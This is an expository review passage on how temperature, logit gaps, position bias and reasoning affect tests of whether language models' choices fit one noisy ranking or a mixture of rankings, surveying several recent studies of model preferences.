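The logit gap is the difference between the scores, or logits, of the two answer tokens. The log odds equal this gap divided by the temperature. Suppose a language model answers "A" 80 percent of the time and "B" 20 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. The odds are 4 to 1, so the logit gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log odds, which squares the odds to 16 to 1, and the model answers "A" 94 percent of the time. A temperature of 2 halves the log odds, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1, and the model answers "A" 67 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest logit, so the model always answers "A".

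### One question and many questions

The logit formula fits any single question, whatever the logits are, so a fit is not evidence of stable preferences. Any two positive probabilities have log odds, which a researcher can always call a difference in value. If a language model behaved like a trembling person and gave its preferred option a probability of 85 percent on every question, its logit gap would always be 1.73, and each question alone would fit the formula perfectly. But if the language model ranked three options, no Fechner model could fit all three pairs, because a Fechner model requires the best option to beat the worst more often than it beats the middle one.

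A Fechner model needs a value V for each option that stays the same across questions. If κ is the number that converts values into logits, the gap between a and b must equal κ(V(a) − V(b)). The gaps then have to add up:

gap(a,b) + gap(b,c) = gap(a,c).

If the first two gaps are both 1, the third should be 2. If it is 0.5, the language model still ranks the options consistently, but its choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. If it is −1, the choices form a cycle. A language model computes new logits for every prompt, and the softmax function does not make the gaps from separate prompts add up.

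### Cycles at temperature zero

Suppose a language model picks a over b, b over c, and c over a at a temperature of 0. In each pair, the logit gap must then favor the option the model picked. Dividing a gap by a positive temperature never changes its sign, so each of these choices has a probability above one half at every temperature, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. A person who answers in a cycle once may have slipped, but sampling noise can't explain the model's cycle, because the software adds none at a temperature of 0.

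Temperature does affect whether the same choices satisfy the triangle inequality, which every mixture of transitive rankings obeys. If the three gaps around the cycle are all 1, the choice probabilities are:

| Temperature | Probability of each choice in the cycle | Sum of the three | Triangle inequality (sum of at most 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.64 | Fails |
| 1 | 73% | 2.19 | Fails |
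| 2 | 62% | 1.87 | Holds |

At any temperature above about 1.44, a researcher who saw only sampled answers could explain this cycle as a mixture of transitive rankings. Temperature doesn't change whether one-token answers satisfy weak or strong stochastic transitivity, because those conditions depend only on which gaps are positive and which are larger.

A cycle in the logits still needn't come from intransitive preferences. Suppose a language model adds 1 to the logit of whichever option comes first and otherwise treats a, b and c as equally good. If the experimenter lists a before b, b before c, and c before a, the model will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Buchanan and Foster therefore asked each question in both orders. For each order they subtracted the second label's logit from the first's, and then they took half the difference between the two results. This cancels any constant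 bonus for the first position.

Commercial services also add a little noise at a temperature of 0. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models more than 200 dilemmas about cultural values, each at least 30 times, at a temperature of 0. The models' agreement with themselves ranged from 91.7 to 100 percent, with a median of about 99.5 percent, and only six were perfectly consistent. Didenko and colleagues attribute such variation to the way services process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the calculations. They cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model wrote 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at a temperature of 0, but the same text every time once the software removed the effect of batching. Such small disturbances should mostly matter when two logits are nearly equal, so a researcher who finds a cycle among close options should check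 that it recurs when the test is repeated.

### Twelve language models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested whether language models have stable preferences by asking them to choose between investment portfolios. In one question, portfolio A had an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, while B had an expected return of 12 percent but was riskier, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. They asked for only "A" or "B" and ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token would be the answer.

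Seven of the twelve models were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Anyone can read these models' logits, so one pass through a model gives its exact choice probabilities. The other five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Buchanan and Foster estimated the probabilities for the OpenAI and Anthropic models by asking each question 20 to 50 times at a temperature of 1. All twelve models answered without reasoning first.

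The diagnostics all run from 0 to 1:

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of the probability on the permitted labels | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | How often the model favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for all |
| Continuity | How often the preference crosses indifference as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than another to better | 1 for all |
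| Transitivity | How often the model favors a over c, given that it favors a over b and b over c | 0.857 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | How evenly the model splits its answers when A and B are the same portfolio | 0 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How little the odds between two portfolios change when a third appears that is worse than both | 0.122 to 0.920 |

A chooser that answered at random would score about 0.5 on transitivity, and eleven of the models scored at least 0.957. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, but its score is based on 25 answers per question, so chance may have reversed some close comparisons. Qwen 3 8B, an open-weight model, had the lowest score of the eleven, 0.957. Its score was computed directly from logits, so sampling noise can't explain its cycles, which made up about 4 percent of the triples that counted.

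These scores somewhat overstate the models' consistency, because in a third of the comparisons one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, which makes a cycle less likely. Rewording the prompt also lowered the transitivity of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Ministral 3, from about 0.99 to 0.89.

The models did much worse when both labels described the same portfolio. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means that the favored label got more than 95 percent of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position also matters when the portfolios differ. When the portfolios swapped places, the open-weight models never picked the same label again if one portfolio was plainly better. They did so in 14 percent of cases when one had a higher return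 and more risk, and in 42 percent when the two were designed to be about equally good. An investor who relied on these models could get a different portfolio just because the options came in a different order.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. On this diagnostic, a score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and a threefold change gives a score of 0.5. Within one prompt, the softmax function guarantees that the odds between "A" and "B" don't depend on the logit of "C". But adding an option changes the prompt, which can change the logits of "A" and "B".

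### How much noise a temperature of 1 adds

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster gave each portfolio the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. They chose a formula in which β multiplies a fixed quantity to avoid the backward predictions that Apesteguia and Ballester found in standard logit models. All twelve models turned out to be risk-averse.

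They also estimated κ, the change in the logit gap when the difference in value grows by one percentage point of return. It was 1.48 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the Fechner formula, the amount of noise s is T/κ, so at a temperature of 1 it is about 0.7 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and about 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. The software samples from both models in the same way, but Llama's choices are nearly 40 times as noisy relative to the differences in value.

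The scores for reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives depend on how far apart the logits are, which complicates the comparison between models. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score on both, perhaps partly because all its logit gaps are small. Raising the temperature would improve any model's scores on these two diagnostics without changing its logits. Consistent with this, when Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same risk aversion but a κ of 1, 2 or 4, the score for irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50 as κ rose.

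The portfolio data also give some evidence on whether a single value scale explains the logit gaps in the open-weight models. On pairs of portfolios that Buchanan and Foster had selected to make the estimates precise, the formula for V accounted for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the gaps, after correcting for position. On randomly chosen pairs, it accounted for only 48 to 71 percent, and the estimates of κ were 7 to 47 percent higher. A Fechner model with the right values and constant noise would give the same κ for both sets of pairs.

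Sampling noise can't explain the misfit, since these gaps are computed directly from the logits. Either the models value portfolios in a way that the formula doesn't capture, or no single scale fits. The transitivity scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure only whether each gap has the right sign, not whether the gaps add up. The estimation method does work when a suitable scale exists. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456 from questions they had not used in training.

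### Where the exact result fails

Some software samples only from the most likely tokens. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. If p is 0.9 and "A" has a probability of 92 percent, the software discards "B" and always answers "A". If "A" had 89 percent and "B" 11 percent, it would keep both. A tiny increase in the logit gap can thus raise the choice probability from 90 percent to 100 percent, so the log odds no longer equal the gap divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster turned this filter off by setting p to 1.

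The result can also fail if several tokens stand for the same answer. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, seven tokens read as "A" and eight as "B" if we ignore spaces and capitalization. Suppose two tokens for "A" have logits of 0 and a single token for "B" has a logit of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" 55 percent of the time, because the probabilities of its two tokens add up. At a temperature of 0, it always answers "B".

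Longer answers can produce larger reversals. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, asked GPT-4o whether it would buy Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither, and let it answer freely. It opened with phrases such as "I would choose" or "Based on the information provided", and the token that settled the choice came sixth on average. The probabilities at that token can depend on the opening. Suppose a model uses one opening 60 percent of the time and then picks Pampers with probability 60 percent. The other 40 percent of the time, it uses a different opening and picks Pampers with probability 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, it usually picks Huggies, and picks Pampers in 36 + 4 = 40 percent of runs. At a temperature of 0, it always uses the first opening and always picks Pampers.

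Reasoning before the answer has the same effect on a larger scale, because temperature affects every step of the reasoning. One option may be almost certain by the time the model reaches the answer token, so a researcher who reads only the final logits would miss most of the randomness. Sun and Zhang add that commercial services may hide the reasoning, and that a model may mention several options before choosing one.

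Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The models' choices became more predictable from the portfolios' values, but their position bias grew. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated bonus for the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits, and in Qwen 3 8B a small bias towards the first position became a larger one towards the second. Reasoning therefore didn't remove the main inconsistency they had found in one-token answers, at least in these small models.

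An experimenter can avoid these complications by requiring a one-word answer, but this may change the choices. When Sun and Zhang required one, GPT-4o's purchases of Pampers were more sensitive to price than in free-form answers.

### Comparing token probabilities with sampled answers

Sun and Zhang proved that token probabilities and sampled choices agree on average at a temperature of 1 without any filter, even for free-form answers. In each run, they took the brands' probabilities at the token that settled the choice and rescaled them to add up to 1. Averaged over many runs, a brand's probability equals the share of runs that choose it, because each run's choice is a random draw from that run's probabilities.

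Sun and Zhang compared token probabilities with sampled choices by varying the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents while Huggies stayed at 30 cents, with 1,000 runs at each of the 16 prices. The two methods gave almost identical demand curves. Token probabilities required far fewer runs because they show how close each choice was. Sun and Zhang needed five runs per price with token probabilities, and 93 with sampled choices, to have a 95 percent chance of estimating price sensitivity to within 10 percent.

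At other temperatures, the two methods can disagree. With Pampers at 31 cents, GPT-4o chose the more popular brand more often at lower temperatures than at a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures moved the brands' shares closer together, and above 1.8 the answers stopped making sense. Sun and Zhang also asked GPT-4o to state its own choice probabilities. It gave Pampers between 42 and 49 percent at every price, although it had almost always chosen Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies. So a language model's stated probabilities are a poor substitute for either measurement.

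Other comparisons support using token probabilities mainly for short answers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites evidence that these probabilities approximate how often a model gives each answer when the query is repeated, but it limits the method to answers of one token. In *MORABLES* (2025), which tests whether language models understand the morals of fables, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o were about equally accurate whether the researchers scored the sampled token or the most probable one. That comparison used only 100 questions and three runs, and two methods can be equally accurate while disagreeing on individual questions.

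*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) describes a less favorable result from 2024, when Wang and colleagues found that the option with the highest probability at the first token often differed from the one the model chose in its written answer, especially in models that were worse at following instructions. This is consistent with the softmax result. If a model is about to write "I would choose", nearly all the probability at the first token is on "I", and the little that remains on "A" and "B" may not reflect the eventual choice. Researchers should therefore check that the permitted labels have most of the probability, as Buchanan and Foster did with their completeness score.

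Some findings change little with temperature. Didenko and colleagues reran 11 of their language models at the temperature each vendor recommends, and the models' ranking on cultural values stayed broadly the same. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three language models choose a hotel room from each of 240 pairs, then fitted logit models to estimate how much each would pay for features such as a harbor view. Their estimates at a temperature of 0 were similar to those from ten runs at 0.7. The one-token result predicts this, because temperature divides the logit weights on price and view by the same number, and the amount a chooser would pay for the view depends only on the ratio of those weights.

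A language model doesn't sample its answers at a temperature of 0, so Reusens and colleagues interpret the noise in a logit model fitted to those answers as differences between the questions that the listed features don't capture. If one weighted sum of the features explained every choice, there would be no such noise and the fitted weights would grow without limit. This happened when they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget. It chose the cheapest room every time, so they could not estimate a logit model.

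## One ranking with noise or several rankings: models fitted to language model choices

A logit model can fit any set of answers a language model gives to a single question. Researchers need many questions about the same options to tell whether the answers reflect one ranking with noise or several rankings. Four studies have compared such answers with one ranking plus noise, with a mixture of several rankings, or with both. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers meant different things by "one ranking" and pooled their data in different ways.

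### One ranking with normal noise

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times per prompt at a temperature of 1, and pooled the answers. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some pairs, concentrating on those whose outcomes seemed close in value.

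They then fitted a Thurstone model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of normal noise σ:

P(a,b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b))).

This is a Fechner model with a separate amount of noise for each pair, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The larger the language model, the better the fitted utilities predicted its choices on other pairs. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large language models have coherent value systems.

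Their accuracy measure tests the ranking but not the noise. They counted a prediction as correct if the option with the higher fitted utility was the one the language model chose more often, so a choice probability of 55 percent counted the same as one of 95 percent. A mixture of rankings would score just as well if its majority choices happened to be transitive. The rate of cycles may also be low partly because the outcomes, such as a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid, are easy to rank.

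Because each outcome has its own noise, this model can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a, b and c have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and noise of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The model predicts that the chooser takes a over b 63 percent of the time, b over c 92 percent, and a over c 74 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 92 percent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true only under their narrow definition, in which the noise on each option is independent and has the same distribution. The term "random utility model" usually covers many other models, including the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted and every mixture of rankings. Mixtures of rankings can violate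 even weak stochastic transitivity, as Ben's choice probabilities of 60, 60 and 40 percent did in the section on transitivity. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity is therefore evidence against one ranking with constant noise, but not against random utility models in general.

### Testing whether the noise is constant

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight language models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings and in both orders, and repeated every version.

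For each triple of items, they calculated how far P(a,c) fell short of the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c). They compared the average shortfall with that of a simulated chooser whose probabilities depend only on the difference between two items' overall win rates, which approximate their unknown utilities. In nearly every combination of model and task, the language model's shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

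Chawla and colleagues conclude that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the choices, but their test rejects only a single set of utilities with the same noise for every pair. One ranking could still explain most of the shortfalls if some pairs are harder to compare than others, though it could not explain a cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices unless that cycle arose by chance.

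They also repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and the shortfall remained too large every time. Pooling different prompts therefore can't be the only cause, but testing each order separately leaves position bias in the data. Suppose a language model adds 1 logit to the first option, the researchers always list x before y and y before z, and y and z are each worth 1.5 logits more than x. The model chooses y over z 73 percent of the time and z over x 62 percent of the time, but it chooses y over x only 62 percent of the time instead of the required 73. Pooling the two orders removes this effect but not the differences between wordings, so the cleanest check would average the two orders within a single wording.

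The option labels may also cause inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues labeled the options with random letters to prevent bias, but according to their published procedure, they drew the letters once per pair and kept them for all the repeats. A preference for certain letters would therefore push a language model's choices towards an item in one pair and against the same item in the next, and repeating the question would not average this out.

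### Several rankings plus random choice

The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose combines all three models of noise. For each comparison, the chooser draws one of up to five sets of utilities, with probability πₖ for set k. It then picks at random with probability tₖ, and otherwise follows strict utility:

P(a,b) = Σₖ πₖ [tₖ/2 + (1 − tₖ) vₖ(a) / (vₖ(a) + vₖ(b))].

The draw of k comes from random-preference models, the ratio is a Fechner model in the logarithm of v, and tₖ is a tremble. Chawla and colleagues included the tremble because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or say they are picking at random. Suppose that, before any tremble, a beats b 90 percent of the time under one set of utilities, which has a weight of 70 percent, and 20 percent of the time under the other. If the chooser picks at random 10 percent of the time, P(a,b) is about 67 percent.

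To count the rankings, they used exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ), which equals 2 for two rankings with equal weights and about 1.4 for weights of 90 and 10 percent. The results were as follows:

| Language model | Whom to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
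| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

*The fitting procedure did not settle on a reliable answer.

One ranking is enough, or nearly enough, in nine of the 28 cases. Gemma 4 31B needs only one for everything except jokes, and Gemma 3 12B for everything except the moral dilemmas. The highest counts are uncertain because the fitted model allowed no more than five rankings. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

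Extra rankings don't necessarily represent different values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put it third and the main one puts it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. A single ranking doesn't necessarily indicate knowledge or coherence either. One ranking was enough to describe some language models' choices about half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest this was because those models had learned too little about isotopes to produce more than one ranking.

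In the nine cases with one ranking, the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than constant noise allows. One ranking was enough to fit OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives, yet its excess shortfall on that task was the fifth largest of the 27 that Chawla and colleagues report. These cases must have some explanation other than a mixture of rankings, such as pairs that differ in difficulty or a preference for certain letters.

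The better evidence for several rankings comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues left out every answer on one fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing choice probabilities. They repeated this until they had left out each pair once. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without trembles. Letter effects probably don't explain this, because the letters on one pair carry no information about the letters on another.

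The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, although most of the language models appeared to have several rankings there too. On these two tasks, the number of fitted rankings is weak evidence of how the language models choose.

Chawla and colleagues included one-ranking models only with constant noise, not with noise that varies between items, as in the model Mazeika and colleagues used. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items. Their comparison therefore shows that constant noise leaves out something predictable about the items, which may or may not be a second ranking.

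### Sampled gamble choices and exact probabilities

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested whether choices fit one ranking or a mixture of rankings, without assuming a particular form of noise. They gave five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's, to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each language model chose between every pair of gambles within a set, in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, answering with a single token each time. This produced 60,000 choices. Pooling the two orders gave 20 answers per language model for each pair in each format.

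Song and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. They compared each of two models, weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings, with one that allows any choice probabilities. Of 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. None came from the base models, which Meta had not trained to hold conversations or follow instructions. The mixture usually had the best score.

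However, a language model without any preferences could get the same score. If it always answers "1", each gamble wins exactly 10 of its 20 comparisons with every other gamble once the researchers pool the two orders. These 50 percent shares fit a mixture of rankings well. Since only 5 percent of all possible choice probabilities for five gambles fit such a mixture, the Bayes factor in its favor is high, about 19. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is exactly 1, because the answers give no information about which gamble the model favors. Song and colleagues found that the base models' choices consistently favored the mixture, but position bias or guessing would also produce this pattern.

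In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling error by reading the first-token probabilities of five language models with reasoning turned off. Each question described two wrongs, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and a professor giving a bad grade to a student he dislikes, and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The researchers wrote six blocks of questions, ordered from the most to the least severe wrongs, and presented each block in two orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per language model and 60 in all, each with 21 choice probabilities.

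| Model of choice | Requirement | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed weakly | The higher-ranked option has a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed decisively | The higher-ranked option has a probability of at least 90% in every pair | 8 |
| Mixture of rankings | Some set of weights on the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 |

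The triangle inequalities are not sufficient for seven options, so Wasson and colleagues had a computer search for suitable weights.

One ranking fit 36 of the 60 sets, far more than expected by chance, since 21 random majorities would form a ranking only about once in 416 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets following one ranking, six of them decisively. Llama 4 did worst, with four sets following one ranking. All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single ranking, so no set resembles the three job offers, where switching between transitive rankings explains a majority cycle that one ranking can't.

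A set can follow one ranking decisively and still fail to fit any mixture of rankings, as one of Llama 4's did. For example, choice probabilities of 99 percent for a over b, 99 percent for b over c, and 95 percent for a over c all follow the ranking a, b, c. But 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. An experimenter with 20 sampled answers per pair could not detect such a small violation, which is one reason Song and colleagues found so few. The violation does count as a failure when the probabilities are read directly from the language model.

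The figure of 13 also depends on the temperature, which was 1. At a high enough temperature, every set would fit a mixture, but the figure of 36 would not change.

Some of the 36 rankings reflect position more than moral judgment. In 26 of the 30 combinations of language model and block, Wasson and colleagues found a different ranking, or different violations, when they swapped the order of the two wrongs. In the fifth block, Llama 4's two rankings agree on only one of 21 pairs. On the other 20, Llama 4 favored the same position in both orders. If the researchers list the principles in a fixed sequence, a language model that always picks the first option will appear to rank them perfectly.

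### Why the studies disagree

The model that Chawla and colleagues fitted is a special case of the mixtures of rankings that Wasson and colleagues tested, because logit noise, trembles, and the two combined all produce such mixtures. If no mixture reproduces a set of choice probabilities exactly, Chawla's model can't either.

The two results are nevertheless compatible because the researchers used different standards:

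| Study | What one ranking has to explain | How the researchers pooled answers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which option wins, with separate noise for each outcome | Over both orders | Accuracy on other pairs |
| Song and colleagues | Which option wins | Over both orders | Bayes factor |
| Chawla and colleagues | The choice probabilities, with constant noise | Over four wordings and both orders | Prediction error on other pairs |
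| Wasson and colleagues | Which option wins | Not pooled in the main test | Exact constraints |

A single ranking does badly in Chawla's study, which tests how well it predicts probabilities with constant noise, and better in Wasson's, which tests only whether it predicts the favorite in each pair. The mixture of rankings predicts better than constant noise but does badly on tests of exact fit. These results are compatible, because a model can fail an exact test and still predict better than its rivals.

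When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. None of Gemini's 12 sets fit a mixture, but their average did. The four average rankings were very similar, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, they report that the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

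Averaging can create a fit to a mixture of rankings. Suppose that in one order a language model's choice probabilities are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c, and 0.6 for a over c. In the other order they are 0, 0 and 0.4. Neither set fits a mixture, but their averages, which are all 0.5, do. Averaging can never destroy a fit to a mixture, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. It can, however, either create or destroy a fit to a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities for the same three pairs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows a single ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

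On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B" regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two orders because they interpret this pattern as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. As evidence, they report that utilities fitted much better after averaging. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models just had a position bias, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were indifferent.

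Chawla's mixtures are also fitted to pooled answers. If a language model ranks people differently under different wordings, the pooled answers are a mixture by construction, and the fitted rankings may belong to different prompts. Researchers would have to fit the mixture to one wording at a time to show that a language model switches between rankings when the prompt stays the same. They could also fit it to Wasson's 60 sets, which are public, and measure how closely a few rankings fit them.

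### Choices as mixtures over reasoning traces

When a language model answers in one token, the prompt determines the logits, and the only random step is the choice of token. A mixture of rankings can describe the resulting probabilities, but no step in the process corresponds to drawing a ranking, and Chawla and colleagues don't claim that one does.

A language model that reasons before answering does draw something first. It writes a reasoning trace, which differs from run to run, and then gives an answer that the trace may have made almost certain. If r is a trace, the choice probability is

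P(a,b) = Σᵣ P(r | a,b) P(a | r,a,b),

where the first factor is the probability of writing that trace when comparing a and b, and the second is the probability of then choosing a. This resembles a random-preference model.

But a random-preference model draws a complete ranking, and the probability of each ranking doesn't depend on which pair the question is about. A trace covers only one pair, and its probability depends on that pair. The three job offers rank a, b, c by pay; b, c, a by distance; and c, a, b by interest. Suppose 90 percent of a language model's traces are about pay when it compares a with b, about distance when it compares b with c, and about interest when it compares c with a. The remaining 10 percent are about distance, interest and pay, respectively.

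The language model then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 90 percent of the time. These probabilities add up to 2.7, but the sum cannot exceed 2 for any mixture of rankings. Yet every trace applies a transitive criterion. The cycle arises because the options being compared affect which criterion the model applies, as they might for a person who notices whatever differs most between two offers.

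Without further assumptions, a mixture over traces can therefore produce any choice probabilities. A language model's choices are such a mixture because of how it generates text, but that doesn't imply they will satisfy the triangle inequality.

To test more directly for a whole ranking, researchers could have a language model reason once about all three jobs, then copy the conversation three times and ask about a different pair in each copy. Separate copies would prevent the model from staying consistent just by reading its earlier answers. If the reasoning settles on a ranking, the three answers will almost never form a cycle, and the ranking will vary from one piece of reasoning to the next. As another check, Chawla and colleagues suggest sorting the reasoning traces by topic to see whether the topics match the fitted rankings.

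### Tests with reasoning turned on

Several of Chawla's language models reason before answering, and one of these, DeepSeek-R1 14B, can be roughly compared with Qwen 2.5 14B, the model that DeepSeek trained to reason to make it. For half-lives, jokes and city populations, fitting the two models' choices took similar numbers of rankings, and DeepSeek-R1's excess violations of strong stochastic transitivity were 39 to 63 percent as large as Qwen's. But on the moral dilemmas, its excess was twice as large as Qwen's, and fitting its choices took more rankings. The two models also differ in the rest of their training, so reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

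Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. The language models compared every version with 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order. Against the same alternative, a language model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. This follows from one ranking with constant noise. It also follows from any mixture of rankings that all put better versions higher, because a ranking that puts the worse version above the alternative must put the better one above it too.

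Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 met this condition in 25 percent of cases, the middle one in 54 percent and the largest in 41 percent. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58, 74 and 59 percent, so even the best model failed in about a quarter of cases, and the largest did about as well as the smallest. The condition is strict in that a single lost comparison out of 20 can break it, but lenient in that a language model that chooses all seven versions every time passes even if it cannot tell them apart. Part of the gain with reasoning could come from more one-sided answers.

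Reasoning made an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, less consistent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the model's answers in the two orders agreed 81.6 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 87.7 percent when it answered immediately. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 but not Llama 3.3, possibly because OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to reason, while Llama 3.3 reasons only when prompted to.

Stronger language models have since replaced all those tested in these studies. None of the studies compares one noisy ranking with several rankings for the same model with reasoning on and off, and Wasson and colleagues call the effect of reasoning on transitivity an open question. Their method can't answer it, because the token probabilities after a single reasoning trace leave out the variation between traces. Researchers would have to sample many traces for every pair, and with a limited number of samples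 they would again miss small violations.

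## What a good fit shows about a language model

Logit models and mixtures of rankings both fit some language models' choices well. Three objections to drawing conclusions from such a fit are partly true, but they weaken some conclusions more than others. The first is that the operator sets the temperature, so the noise isn't the language model's own error. The second is that some of the variation comes from fixed habits, such as choosing whichever option comes first, rather than from noise. The third is that the logits belong to answer labels like "A" and "B", not to the kayaks or portfolios that the labels stand for.

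### Noise that the operator sets

A person who picks the worse of two gambles has usually made a mistake, perhaps by misreading a number or forgetting what they had decided. A language model can give its less probable answer without any error. If it gives "A" a probability of 73 percent, the software will still sometimes draw "B". The model computes the same logits on those runs as on the runs that produce "A", and an operator who set the temperature to 0 would get "A" every time. To call "B" a mistake, a researcher needs some reason to treat the most probable answer as the one the model prefers.

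Being about as inconsistent as people therefore doesn't count in a language model's favor. If its logit gaps are all 1, a temperature of about 0.57 makes it switch answers on 25 percent of repeated questions, which is well within the human range. Other temperatures would produce almost any rate below 50 percent.

The operator sets one temperature for all questions, so it can't determine which questions the model finds close. People switch often on hard pairs of gambles and rarely take a plainly worse one. A language model with the same gap between the options on every question couldn't reproduce that pattern at any temperature. The size of the gaps also differs between models. At the same temperature, one of Buchanan and Foster's models was nearly 40 times as noisy as another, relative to the differences in value. So the way noise varies across questions comes from the model, while its overall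 level depends on both the model and the operator.

### A model that always picks the first option

Suppose a language model always picks the first option. Once a researcher pools both orders, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons. These shares fit a mixture of rankings, as in the gamble experiment, and they also fit a Fechner model that gives all the options the same value. The pooled choices look like those of someone who is indifferent between all the options and tosses a coin each time, but the language model's answer to any given prompt is certain. The researcher can see this by splitting the data by order, since each option wins every time it comes first and never when it comes second.

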